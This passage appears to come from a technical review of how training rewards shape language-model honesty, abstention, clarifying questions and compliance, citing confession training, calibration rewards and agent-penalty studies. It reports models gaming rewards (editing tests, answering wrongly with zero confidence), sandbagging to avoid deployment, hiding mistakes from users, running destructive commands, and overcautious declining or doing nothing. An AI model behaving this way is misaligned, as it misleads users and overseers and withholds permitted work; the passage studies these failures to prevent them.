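The first three tests closely resemble the training tasks. The last row is better evidence of what users encounter. The rate fell by 56% there, compared with 64% to 90% in the others. For that row, a monitoring model read the chain of thought (the working text a model writes before its answer) and flagged signs of deception. On an internal test set, the monitor caught 84% of deceptive conversations, and 81% of its flags were correct. If deception is rarer in real use than in that test set, a larger share of its flags will be false alarms.

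GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways besides this training, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from rewarding admissions. But the drops are largest where the obstacle is most obvious. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5 without web access answered 55% correctly and 40% incorrectly, so it declined to answer only about one question in twenty. The figures for o3 were 54% and 46%. GPT-5 had become much more likely to report a missing image than to decline a factual question it couldn't answer.

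### Scoring the model's stated confidence

A model that is unsure can also give its best answer and say how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with the reward

R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and q is the model's stated confidence, between 0 and 1. The squared term is the Brier score, long used in weather forecasting. A wrong answer earns −1 if given with full confidence and 0 if given with zero confidence.

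At first sight this invites a trick: the model could give an answer it knows to be wrong, state zero confidence and lose nothing on the squared term. The trick does not pay. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The second part is zero when q equals p, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right. That reward is p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. With an answer that is 60% likely to be right, its average reward is 0.36 if it states 60% and 0.20 if it states 100%. A deliberately wrong answer gets at most 0.

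*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula by considering a user who acts on an answer only if the stated confidence exceeds some threshold. The threshold is higher when mistakes do more harm, and it is not given to the model. Averaging the user's gains and losses over all thresholds, each equally likely, gives correctness minus the squared error. Overstating confidence lowers the reward because some users then act on answers they should have ignored.

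Damani and colleagues tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. One set of 20,000 training questions required the model to combine facts from two paragraphs, and the researchers removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other datasets |
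|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, then prompted to analyse its uncertainty | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The new reward nearly eliminated the error on the training task and lowered accuracy by about one point. Prompting alone had little effect. In mathematics, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. On unfamiliar datasets the error was 0.21, which is still large, and Damani and colleagues report that the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence the model states during its reasoning.

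Rewarding honesty doesn't conflict with rewarding results here, as long as the weights are right. If the squared error in stated confidence counts k times as much as correctness, a model that truthfully reports its chance p of being correct earns (1 − k)p + kp² on average. With k at 2, this is negative whenever p is below one half, so the model earns more by deliberately answering wrongly and stating zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found models doing this. At this weight, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a similar set of questions was 53.0% on the easy ones and 9.6% on the hard ones, compared with 62.7% and 21.0% after training on correctness alone. Its accuracy fell almost to zero on one mathematics dataset but barely changed on another. Some replies read only "Unknown",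 with a confidence of 0. At a weight of 1, accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training.

These replies were perfectly honest by the measure in use. The stated confidence was accurate because the model had made sure of failing.

The method also depends on what counts as correct. If an answer counts as correct whenever the test passes, the coding agent can edit the test, state 100% confidence and collect the full reward of 1. Its confidence is accurate by that definition, but the user still has broken code. Calibration rewards improve honesty about the chance of success, but not necessarily about how the model succeeded.

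### When an honest answer has to outbid a bluff

The two goals do compete when a program can check one answer but not the other. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies a model that judges whether code is correct. The model can reply "buggy" and give an input on which the code fails, which a program can test. It can also reply "correct", which no finite set of tests can prove. In the experiments, "correct" earns a reward of b without any check, so a model that bluffs by calling buggy code correct always receives b. A working counterexample earns r, and a failed one earns nothing.

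If the model finds a working counterexample with probability p, honesty earns pr on average and the bluff earns b. Honesty should therefore survive when

p · r / b > 1

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this in seven settings, with small models working on logic puzzles, code and school mathematics. No run that started above 1 collapsed, which they define as giving the honest verdict on at most 20% of the items that call for it. Most runs that started well below 1 did collapse. On one set of logic puzzles, a simple classifier that the researchers had fitted to the model's internal activity before training could still identify the right answer after the collapse, so the model had learned to misreport something it still represented correctly.

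Just below the threshold, the outcome depends on whether the model improves before it stops making honest attempts. At a ratio of 0.95, Bottman and Oblomkov compared rewards based on checking each honest attempt with rewards given at random at the same starting rate. In all four runs with the checker, honesty fell and then recovered to between 68% and 85%, because the remaining honest attempts succeeded more often. Honesty collapsed in all four runs with random rewards.

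Increasing the reward for honesty does not solve the problem, because models also give an over-rewarded verdict when it is false. At a ratio of 3, the two code models called only 45% and 52% of the correct programs correct. At a ratio of 2, they did about as well on these programs as before training. For the first model, which found a working counterexample 73.5% of the time, the reward for a counterexample had to be at least 1.4 times the reward for the unchecked verdict, and the predicted upper limit was about 3 times.

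The reward for admitting failure has a similar workable range. If it is too small, bluffing still earns more on hard tasks, where p is low, and if it is too large, the agent can learn to report failures that did not happen. One remedy in the experiments was to start with a large reward and reduce it once the model had become more skilled. On the harder logic puzzles, this kept honesty at 67% or more in three runs, while models trained at the same ratio from the start ended at 47% or lower. The experiments are artificial because the researchers chose not to run hidden tests that could have caught most of the bluffs, whereas real graders miss things unintentionally.

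### A separate reward for the report

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that rewards honest reporting separately from the main answer, so that the two don't compete. The model first answers as usual. A system message then asks it for a report listing every explicit and implicit instruction the answer should have followed, whether it did, and any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A judge scores the report for completeness and accuracy. That score trains only the report, and nothing the model admits lowers the reward for its answer.

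The separation matters because a penalty for admitting a breach can outweigh the reward for honesty. Suppose the judge accepts an honest confession with probability 0.9 and a false denial with probability 0.5, and an accepted report receives a reward of 1. The expected reward for confessing is then 0.4 higher. If an admission also reduces the model's task reward by w, confessing has the higher expected reward only while w is below 0.4. In the earlier coding example, the deduction for a detected breach had to exceed 0.56 to remove the incentive to discard the user's edits. If the agent's own admission is the only evidence of the breach, a deduction that large gives denial the higher expected reward.

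Even when confessions are rewarded separately, the model might fool the confession judge too. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that telling the truth is usually easier. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating maximises the task reward. But even if a false denial also has a 50% chance of passing, an honest confession earns more reward on average if the judge can verify it more than half the time. The judge often can, because a model that rigged a test can show exactly how, and checking one specific admission is easier than searching a whole answer for faults.

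Their best evidence comes from an experiment with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. During training it learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of some other length, and the judge became worse at noticing the failures. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet the model became more likely to admit that it had missed the word counts, until it did so nearly 100% of the time. In one example, it added false counts to a chef's letter and then reported that it had not met the requirement.

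OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-5 to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases, so the share of breaches that went unreported would be higher. If the model broke its instructions in a third of cases, for example, it failed to report about 13% of its breaches. OpenAI attributes most of these failures to confusion, for example when an instruction was ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake.

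### Does training do more than asking?

Sam Marks, whose group at Anthropic also works on honesty training, doubts that these results show an improvement in honesty. Untrained GPT-5 already confessed well when prompted, and training raised the rate only somewhat. The training tasks gave the model no obvious reason to lie in its report. OpenAI found no deliberate omissions in the failed confessions of either the trained or the untrained model, so training may have had no lies to remove. Marks thinks the model most likely learned to write more thorough reports. He considers that useful, but it would not necessarily help with a model that deliberately hides something.

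The word-count experiment is harder to explain this way, since the model was tricking one judge while it confessed to another. But OpenAI had not repeated the experiment without the confession training. Marks expected a model that learned the trick to still admit it when asked, perhaps more often than before.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved round of training. A separate judge, given the misconduct each test was meant to detect, sorted the confessions by whether they admitted it. After training, a model that had misbehaved was much more likely to report that it had failed an objective because of the misconduct, whereas before training it had often reported being unsure. Training changed little when the model had behaved well.

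This answers part of the objection. The tests differed from the training tasks and used a different judge, so training did add something beyond prompting. But a shift from "unsure" to "failed" could come from greater honesty or from more careful checking. Marks proposes a more informative test, which is to find a situation in which the untrained model lies when asked to confess and see whether confession training stops it.

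In one test, however, the model's full confessions became less common after training. The model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to fail on purpose. Barak and colleagues read the failures and found mostly borderline cases, in which the model admitted submitting wrong answers but left out that it had done so to stay below the limit. For a developer deciding whether to trust the model, the omitted reason is probably more important than the admission.

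Anthropic's experiments did test models under pressure to lie. In three of the five tests, researchers had trained the model to lie, and in the other two the pressure came from the context. Marks reports that training models to admit deception, on data unrelated to these tests, raised honesty from 27% to 52% on average. Giving the model a special place for honest answers did no better than ordinary honesty training, which counts against the idea that a separate channel makes confessions work. The measured gains may also be too high. *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines models that researchers trained to follow a secret instruction and then to report it. These models often stopped following the instruction but still claimed to follow it. Counting these claims as honest admissions would overstate the effect of the training.

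### What a confession leaves in place

Confessions reveal misconduct but don't remove the reward for it. In the example with a 10% chance of a real solution and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, the model still earns five times as much on average by cheating, and it can also earn the full confession reward. OpenAI writes that confessions "do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it." Developers can use the reports to fix a faulty test or remove a task from training. If they deduct reward for each admission, they bring back the incentive to deny misconduct.

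A single combined reward can discourage both misconduct and dishonesty if the judge detects the breach without the model's help and the reward values are in the right range. When detection depends on the model's own account, a separate reward for honesty is better. Training can also use both methods, with program checks that lower the task reward for the breaches they catch and a separately rewarded confession for the rest, as long as the confession never affects the task reward.

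Even when a model's answers and confessions are rewarded separately, both rewards train the same weights. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that honesty training could therefore harm ordinary performance. It trains the honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the developer switches off while the model does its normal work. This protects the main model's performance, but it also prevents the honesty training from making the main answers more honest.

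Confession training does not reliably make models tell users the truth about what they did. OpenAI found models that hid misconduct in the answer, which the user reads, and then admitted it in the confession. For example, a coding agent could tell the user that it fixed the code, then tell the developer, when asked, that it edited the test. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer the questions it gets honestly but leave out things nobody thought to ask about.

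Later incidents at OpenAI suggest that truthful reporting to users remains difficult. In September 2026, *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data. *‘Be transparent only if asked’* (Garfinkle, 2026) described notes that OpenAI's agents had left behind. Six cases aren't enough to tell how common the behaviour is or what training produced it. But a model that followed the rule in Garfinkle's title could do very well on confessions while giving its users false summaries. To make the summaries truthful, a developer has to reward honesty in them too, and there the model can again lose its task reward by admitting what it did.

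## Can a reward teach a model when to ask and when to stop?

A truthful summary comes only at the end of the work, when the agent may already have guessed what an unclear instruction meant or kept going on a task it could not finish by permitted means. Training encourages the agent to ask a question or stop instead only if doing so earns more reward than going ahead.

### The threshold for stopping

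Suppose a right result earns 1, a wrong result costs c, and stopping earns s. A policy with a chance p of success earns p − (1 − p)c on average by proceeding. This is more than s when

p > (s + c) / (1 + c)

Under a plain right-or-wrong reward, the penalty for a wrong result (c) and the reward for stopping (s) are both 0, so proceeding has a higher expected reward than stopping whenever success is possible. Adding a penalty for wrong results doesn't change this if the scoring program also counts stopping as a wrong result, because s then equals −c and the threshold for proceeding is still 0. With c at 1 and s at 0, the policy should proceed only when its chance of success is better than even.

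The chance p includes success by forbidden routes. In the earlier coding example, discarding the user's edits gives the agent a 0.8 chance of passing the test even when an honest repair is hopeless. If the task reward depends only on the result, the reward for stopping must exceed 0.8, and the agent would then abandon every honest repair with a chance below 80%. If a gate withholds the task reward from nine out of ten breaches, the expected reward for discarding the edits falls to 0.08. A stopping reward of 0.1 is then enough, and the agent gives up only on repairs with a chance below 10%. A reward for stopping can therefore reduce the pressure to cheat, but unless a judge catches most of the cheating, it also makes the agent abandon many honest repairs.

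### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Most experiments on stopping use questions instead of agent tasks, and the model stops by declining to answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how training on right answers affects this behaviour. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. One 7-billion-parameter model declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three declined 1% or less after training.

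Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. Another model wrote these, for example by deleting a number needed for the solution. The reward was 1 for solving an answerable problem or declining an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. The same 7-billion-parameter model now declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy on five sets of answerable problems fell by 0 to 7 points. The smallest model barely learned to decline until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data.

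A larger share cost more. When half the problems were unanswerable, the average accuracy of one model fell from about 55% to 45%, and that of another from 36% to 25%. The reward itself can explain much of this. Let u be the chance that a problem is unanswerable and a the chance of solving it if it is answerable. Answering earns (1 − u)a and declining earns u, so answering pays only when

u < a / (1 + a)

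If half the problems are unanswerable and the model cannot tell which, it maximizes its expected reward by declining all of them. On a problem it would solve only 10% of the time, declining has the higher expected reward once the chance that the problem is unanswerable exceeds about 9%. Mistakes in the data add to this incentive. In a manual check, about 13% of the rewritten problems fell short of the standard, and training rewarded the model for declining any of these that were still solvable.

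One of the models also declined 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, although it had trained only on mathematics. Shi and colleagues conclude that their models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But all the answerable test questions were mathematical, so the model may have learned to decline factual questions in general.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, avoid the need for unanswerable problems. Their reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. In group-relative training, this reinforces declining when the group contains more wrong answers than right ones, which matches the 50% threshold. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on factual questions, supplied with documents from a search, and also tried other rewards for declining:

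| Training | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Declining counts as wrong | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Declining earns −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| Declining earns 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Declining earns 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

As the formula predicts, the model declined more often as the threshold rose, but the extra refusals became less useful. Raising the reward for declining from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by only 1.1. Raising it again to 0.5 cut wrong answers by 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1.

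### Stopping too often

The model trained with a neutral reward for declining did not become overcautious in general. On school mathematics, which was not part of its training, it declined 2.7% of the problems and solved slightly more than before. An older method collects the questions that a model fails in all of 256 attempts, changes their answers to "I don't know", and trains the model to imitate the result. A model trained this way declined 91.3% of the same mathematics problems and solved 2.4%. Wei and colleagues also tried giving a full point for declining questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. This lowered the overall score, which they attribute to the list of failed questions becoming outdated as the model learned.

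Even the neutral reward can reduce the number of right answers when the model has little relevant information. Without search results, a different model with 7 billion parameters answered 12.9% of the questions across four datasets wrongly, down from 61.4%, but the share it answered correctly also fell, from 22.7% to 18.6%.

In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object that a fixed reward for declining treats all questions as equally difficult. They add 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each rollout that declines, where p̂ is the share of attempted answers in the group that are right. The added term makes declining more attractive on hard questions and less attractive on easy ones, but the term changes sign at a success rate of 50%, so the threshold stays where it was. In a single training run, the method gave better decisions about when to decline on 17 of 31 datasets, which is weak evidence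 of an improvement. In the same comparison, preference tuning reduced one model's accuracy on one dataset to 69.6%, against more than 87% for the other methods, because the model declined too often.

These thresholds apply to each question separately, but training changes a single set of weights. In Bottman and Oblomkov's code experiments, when one verdict was rewarded too highly, the model also gave it for programs where it was wrong. Similarly, too large a reward for stopping could lead a model to stop on easy tasks, a mild form of the inaction trap.

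### Stopping in the middle of a task

An agent can also give up after it has started. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) adds a stop action that earns a fixed reward between 0 and 1, and the model can choose it at any point in its reasoning. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the model should stop once its remaining chance of success falls below the stopping reward, however much effort it has already spent. With a stopping reward of 0.2, the coding agent should try an eleventh repair only if it has at least a 20% chance of eventually succeeding.

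For agents, the evidence that a task is impossible may appear only after several steps. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) distinguishes three reasons to stop: something the task requires is missing, the instructions conflict or leave out a necessary detail, or an input looks usable but has an obstacle that the agent discovers while working. In each case the agent has to stop and identify the problem. The evaluation also includes tasks that the agent should complete, so an agent that always stops does badly. Feasibility is treated as a property of the task, so an agent that tries a feasible task and fails has not necessarily made a mistake by trying. The paper uses the scores to choose a harness, the software that surrounds the model, and not to train the model.

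Training would need many impossible tasks. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) makes them from ordinary ones, much as OpenAI disabled tools when it trained GPT-5. Several agent systems attempt each task, and the researchers identify the tools that every successful run used. Removing those tools should make the task impossible, but there may still be a solution without them that no agent found. Rewarding the agent for stopping would then teach it to give up on a feasible task.

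A user also needs to know why the agent stopped. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter model to decline unanswerable questions and explain what is missing or wrong. On these questions, it matched or outperformed much larger models. Larger models and models with stronger reasoning were not consistently better at declining, so developers probably can't rely on general improvements in models to produce this skill.

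### The threshold for asking

If the missing information is something the user knows, the agent can ask for it and carry on. Let p₀ be the chance of success without asking, p₁ the chance after the user's reply, and k the cost of the question. Asking pays when

(1 + c)(p₁ − p₀) > k

Suppose the coding agent cannot tell which of two versions of a line the user wants. If it guesses, it picks the right version half the time, and its repair then works 80% of the time. Asking raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8. If success earns a reward of 1 and wrong results carry no penalty, asking increases the expected reward as long as the penalty for asking is less than 0.4.

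An outcome reward can therefore favour asking if somebody answers. In the first example of the coding agent, the rollout that asked a question earned nothing because it ended with the question. Developers can avoid this with a simulated user, a language model that knows what the user wants and replies to the agent. But if the simulated user states everything at the start, p₁ equals p₀ and asking cannot raise the expected reward. Any penalty for extra turns then teaches the model never to ask. According to *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), developers almost always train and test agents with simulated users who are cooperative and fully informative.

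### Rewards for asking, and empty questions

Developers can also reward the question itself. *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 25,000 synthetic booking conversations in which the user's request was ambiguous. A judge scored each clarifying question for qualities such as relevance, clarity and specificity. The model also earned points for writing its reasoning and question in the required format, but none for completing the booking.

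The model's success rate on booking tasks rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and the average conversation shortened from 8.1 to 5.8 turns, which suggests that the questions were useful. However, preference tuning on pairs of conversations with and without clarification reached 45.7%, so most of the improvement may come from the examples rather than the reward. The test tasks also came from the same part of the booking dataset as the training conversations. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that their reward has no penalty for needless questions and could encourage long or repetitive ones. They did not measure how often the model asked when the request was already clear.

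A reward for asking can produce empty questions because the judge scores the question's wording, not what the user's reply contributes. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) gives an example from a financial table with figures for two years. A user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" without naming the year. One model asks for more context, the user repeats the request, and the model gives a wrong figure. A model trained to ask useful questions asks which period the user means and then answers correctly. A reward for asking alone would give both models the same score.

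In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a reward based on a judge's view of question quality. A small model watched a customer-service agent and could ask the user questions. Training the small model on the judge's scores raised success on retail tasks from 16.5% to 18.3%, but lowered it from 13.3% to 8.0% on airline tasks, which were not in the training data. The airline figures are rough because there were only 50 tasks.

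More detailed scoring can discourage some empty questions. *When and What to Ask* (2026) removes information from a request and lists what is missing. A question scores −0.8 if it asks about none of the missing items, 0.8 if it covers some of them, and 1 if it covers them all. Answering too early scores −2, as does still asking in the last turn. But if training adds up the scores for each turn, two partial questions score 1.6 in total and one complete question scores 1, which favours spreading the questions over several turns.

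*Asking What Matters* (2026) rewards clarifying questions about software tasks for being answerable, relevant, different from one another and not already answered in the request. The researchers did not base the reward on success in the software task because each set of questions would require a full agent run of up to 30 steps. Three of the four scores are shares of the questions asked, so a single safe question can do as well on these three as a complete set, even if it leaves most of the gaps in the request unaddressed.

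### Paying for the information gained

Deng and colleagues base their main reward on what the user's reply adds. Let G be a text describing the user's true goal, L its length in tokens (the units of text a model processes), x the conversation so far, Q the question and A the reply. The reward is

R = (1/L) · [ log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x) ]

P is the probability that a language model gives to the goal. If the reply makes the true goal more probable, the question earns a positive reward. Asking nothing earns 0, so a question that only distracts the model earns less than not asking. By step 200 of training, the average reward was about 0.15, which means each token of the goal had become about 16% more probable on average.

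A simulated user that is too helpful would undermine this reward, because if it answered "How can I help?" with its entire goal, that generic question would earn the highest reward. Deng and colleagues therefore used a strict simulated user that gives task information only in reply to a specific, relevant question. *InfoPO* (2026), which rewards questions by how much the reply changes the agent's next action, describes a similar risk called "open-question reward hacking". A model could keep asking broad questions because long replies change its behaviour, even if they contain no information needed for the task.

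Training with the information reward cut the small model's questions from 4.2 to 1.3 per task. Clarification raised the average success rate across five agents from 23.6% to 27.3%, with most of the gain on airline tasks. For the 8-billion-parameter agent in the main experiment, success rose from 15.4% to 17.8%. Giving that agent the user's full goal at the start raised success only to 18%, so missing information was a minor cause of its failures, and the questions achieved most of the gain possible from supplying it.

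Deng and colleagues also found that asking too many questions can lower the success rate. When they forced the model to ask questions within a fixed allowance, average success rose from about 15% with no questions to more than 21% at a moderate allowance, then levelled off or fell at higher ones. They suggest that unnecessary exchanges distract the agent.

Li and colleagues reward the decision to ask separately from the quality of the question. They reward each question according to how much the reply raises the probability of the correct answer. A second reward depends on whether the dataset labels the request as ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 if it asks at least once about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 if it doesn't ask. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear request, and gets no bonus for answering one directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about financial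 tables and removed each part of the reward in turn. They measured answer quality by the overlap between the words of the model's answer and those of the correct one.

| Reward | Answer quality | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| With information gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| With the ambiguity bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
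| With both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

When trained on the outcome reward alone, the model asked about fewer than one in ten ambiguous requests, although the simulated user would have answered. The ambiguity bonus accounts for most of the increase in asking, and information gain makes the questions more useful. Without the bonus, the share of questions that were faulty roughly doubled. In some of the faulty questions, the model also wrote the user's reply, and in others it only restated the request.

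A model trained with the full reward still asks many needless questions. Only 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so at the rates in the table, about three in five of the model's questions are about clear requests. The reward for information gain contributes to this, because a question that gets a very informative reply can earn up to 0.6 before normalisation, twice the penalty for asking about a clear request. On two sets of general-knowledge questions, the model asked less often, in 5.6% and 9.4% of cases.

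Which model calculates the probabilities can matter too. Li and colleagues used a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. When they used the current policy instead, answer quality fell to 0.607 and the model asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous requests. They attribute this to the reward shifting as the policy changes. Deng and colleagues calculated their reward with the current policy and saw no collapse, so a frozen copy may not be necessary in every design.

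Both methods depend on information that a developer has only in a constructed task. Computing the reward requires the true goal or the correct answer, and Li and colleagues' method also requires a label for each ambiguous request. Real users may not know exactly what they want, or may answer a specific question vaguely.

### Why more questions may not help

Bao and colleagues studied this by replacing some of the simulated user's sentences with "[inaudible]" before the agent saw them. With about 40% of the sentences missing, a trained agent's success on retail tasks fell from 53.9% to 41.2%. Training the agent with incomplete replies did not reliably make it better at handling them.

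Telling the agent to ask when a reply might be incomplete did not help either. On booking tasks, this instruction made it ask five times as often when a reply was missing a sentence, but success rose by 1.9 points for the untrained model and fell by 1.2 points for the trained one, both within the noise.

To see when a question helps, the researchers took 150 conversations at the point where important information seemed to have gone missing and continued each one in several ways. Restoring the missing words raised the average reward by 11 points. Making the agent ask the user once to repeat the reply recovered 41% of this gain, but asking after every missing sentence recovered only 12%. A later audit found that 105 of the conversations had lost a detail the booking required, and in those a single question recovered 25%. Timing therefore seems to matter more than the number of questions, although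 even a well-timed question recovered less than half of the gain.

The agents also struggled to recognise which details were missing. In a rough test, models with 4 billion parameters correctly listed 62% to 65% of the missing details, but also wrongly listed 53% to 58% of the details they had received. A much larger model listed 75% of the missing details and only 2% of those it had received. Small models may ask the wrong questions because they lose track of the conversation, and a reward for asking does not correct that.

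Bao and colleagues added a reward bonus of 0.1 for any attempt to repair a gap in the conversation. Success did not improve, and 36% of the bonuses went to routine questions after the user's opening message. When they gave the bonus only for recovering a hidden detail, it changed the comparison in just 1.9% of groups, too few to teach the model anything.

A different way of assigning credit worked better. Ordinary group-relative training gives every turn in a conversation the same advantage, so a good question in a failed booking counts as a mistake. Bao and colleagues had the agent write down what the task required, what was missing and what its recent actions had achieved. They then compared turns from different rollouts that had reached the same situation. If the agent asked for the missing day in one rollout and succeeded, but booked without it in another and failed, the question received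 the credit. On booking tasks with incomplete replies, where the reward still depended only on the result, success rose from 72.0% to 76.8% for a 2-billion-parameter model and from 74.8% to 81.5% for the 4-billion-parameter one.

### Asking for permission

Asking for permission may add nothing to the result. On the retail tasks, the reward depended only on whether the shop's database was correct at the end. When the masking hid the customer's "yes", the untrained agent asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18%. After training with a fully informative user, the agent went ahead 78% of the time.

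The customer had agreed, so going ahead produced the correct database and asking again only used up a turn. But the agent could not know this, because an inaudible "no" would have looked the same. Training had not directly penalised asking again, but it had weakened this useful habit because the habit made no difference to the score.

Rewards for information would probably not protect this habit either. If the customer's goal is already clear, a "yes" barely changes its probability, so the question earns almost no reward. Asking would have some value if simulated customers sometimes refused. If a share d of customers refuse, and respecting a refusal counts as a right result, asking raises the chance of a right result by d. It increases the expected reward when d(1 + c) exceeds k, where c is the penalty for acting without permission and k is the penalty for asking. If 2% of customers refuse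 and k is 0.05, c has to be more than 1.5. A developer can avoid this calculation by having a program check that the customer's agreement reached the agent before the database changed, and fail the rollout if it did not.

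## Do penalties for forbidden actions keep agents in bounds in experiments?

A program that detects a forbidden action can fail the whole rollout, or it can penalise only that action and keep the reward for the result. In experiments with small models, penalising only the action has greatly reduced destructive commands and other breaches. This approach is less reliable when the forbidden action is the easiest way to succeed, or when no program can detect it.

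### A penalty attached to the action

Li and Shi designed their method for agents that make phone calls on people's behalf. Such an agent should not call outside business hours, keep phoning someone who doesn't answer, or skip a bank's identity checks. These rules are outcome-neutral, because a call that breaks them can still settle a billing dispute.

In their method, a program examines each action together with the state in which the agent took it. The action's tokens receive a penalty if it breaks a rule and a credit if it meets an obligation, such as completing the identity check. For the coding agent, a rule might require a backup before any command that discards unsaved edits. Running the command without a backup would incur the penalty, and making the backup would earn the credit. As described earlier, these scores are normalised separately from the outcome reward. Training also includes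 a few scripted examples of compliant behaviour, and the penalties and credits are faded out once the agent reliably complies.

Li and Shi first tested this on simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks. The rules required the agent to check a precondition before acting, read data before changing it, and not repeat a request that had just been refused. Models trained on results alone solved the tasks but broke rules in nearly every attempt. In models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the full method kept almost all attempts free of breaches, and success stayed high. The agents took about as many actions as before, so they had not complied simply by doing less.

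Li and Shi ran a more realistic test on TerminalBench, in which an agent runs real commands inside an isolated container. They penalised destructive commands, such as deleting a whole directory or dropping a database. Over five runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, the penalty cut destructive commands from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt. The success rate was 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without it, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The penalised model also took about 13 productive actions per attempt, compared with about 4 without the penalty.

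This is a large reduction, but it still leaves about two destructive commands in every three attempts. The low success rates also make this an easier test of the penalty. When nearly every attempt fails, the outcome reward rarely favours one command over another, so the penalty rarely has to outweigh it. The simulated tasks have a similar limitation, because breaking their rules doesn't determine whether the agent succeeds. Li and Shi expect the benefit to persist in more capable models and in live phone calls, but they have not tested either.

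### The inaction trap

The inaction trap, in which a penalised agent learns to do nothing, can start from a group of failed attempts. Suppose the coding agent fails a task in all four of its rollouts. In two it deletes a file and loses 0.5, in one it tries a harmless repair, and in one it does nothing. The repair and the idle rollout both score 0, which is above the group average of −0.25, so training reinforces them equally. Since other repair attempts might break a rule and doing nothing never does, doing nothing scores best on average over many failed tasks.

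Li and Shi observed this collapse in a 30-billion-parameter model that was learning to prove theorems. When the only training signal was a penalty for proof steps that caused errors, success fell to almost zero in all three runs. Adding a credit for progress rescued one run completely, but the other two still collapsed. Three kinds of reward without any penalty kept working in every run.

The trap also appeared in airline customer service, where Li and Shi applied generic rules such as confirming before a risky action. The agent soon stopped taking risky actions. Rules based on the airline's procedures, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, avoided this collapse because the agent needs that information to succeed, but they did no better on average than the outcome reward alone.

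Li and Shi attribute the airline collapse to generic rules that had nothing to do with success, but this explanation is awkward because they define the rules their method is meant to teach in almost the same way. Asking for confirmation is a typical conduct rule, and the agent can always comply by never taking an action that needs it. The method may therefore depend on the agent succeeding often enough for the outcome reward to discourage inaction.

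From these and other experiments, Li and Shi derive four design rules:

- Penalise specific actions that a program can recognise, never a lack of progress.
- Keep the outcome reward as the agent's main reason to act.
- Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action.
- Make sure the agent sometimes tries the compliant action during training, and choose a target it cannot fake.

### Showing the agent what to do instead

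On the simulated tasks, without the credit and the scripted examples, the penalty did not reliably produce agents that both succeeded and complied. In another experiment, the agent had to write to a protected file, but the write silently did nothing unless the agent had first read an access-control file and requested permission. The untrained model never read the access-control file, even when the prompt stated the rule. Every method based only on rewards failed completely, because a credit cannot reinforce an action the agent never takes. With a single scripted demonstration, training reached perfect success on new versions of the task.

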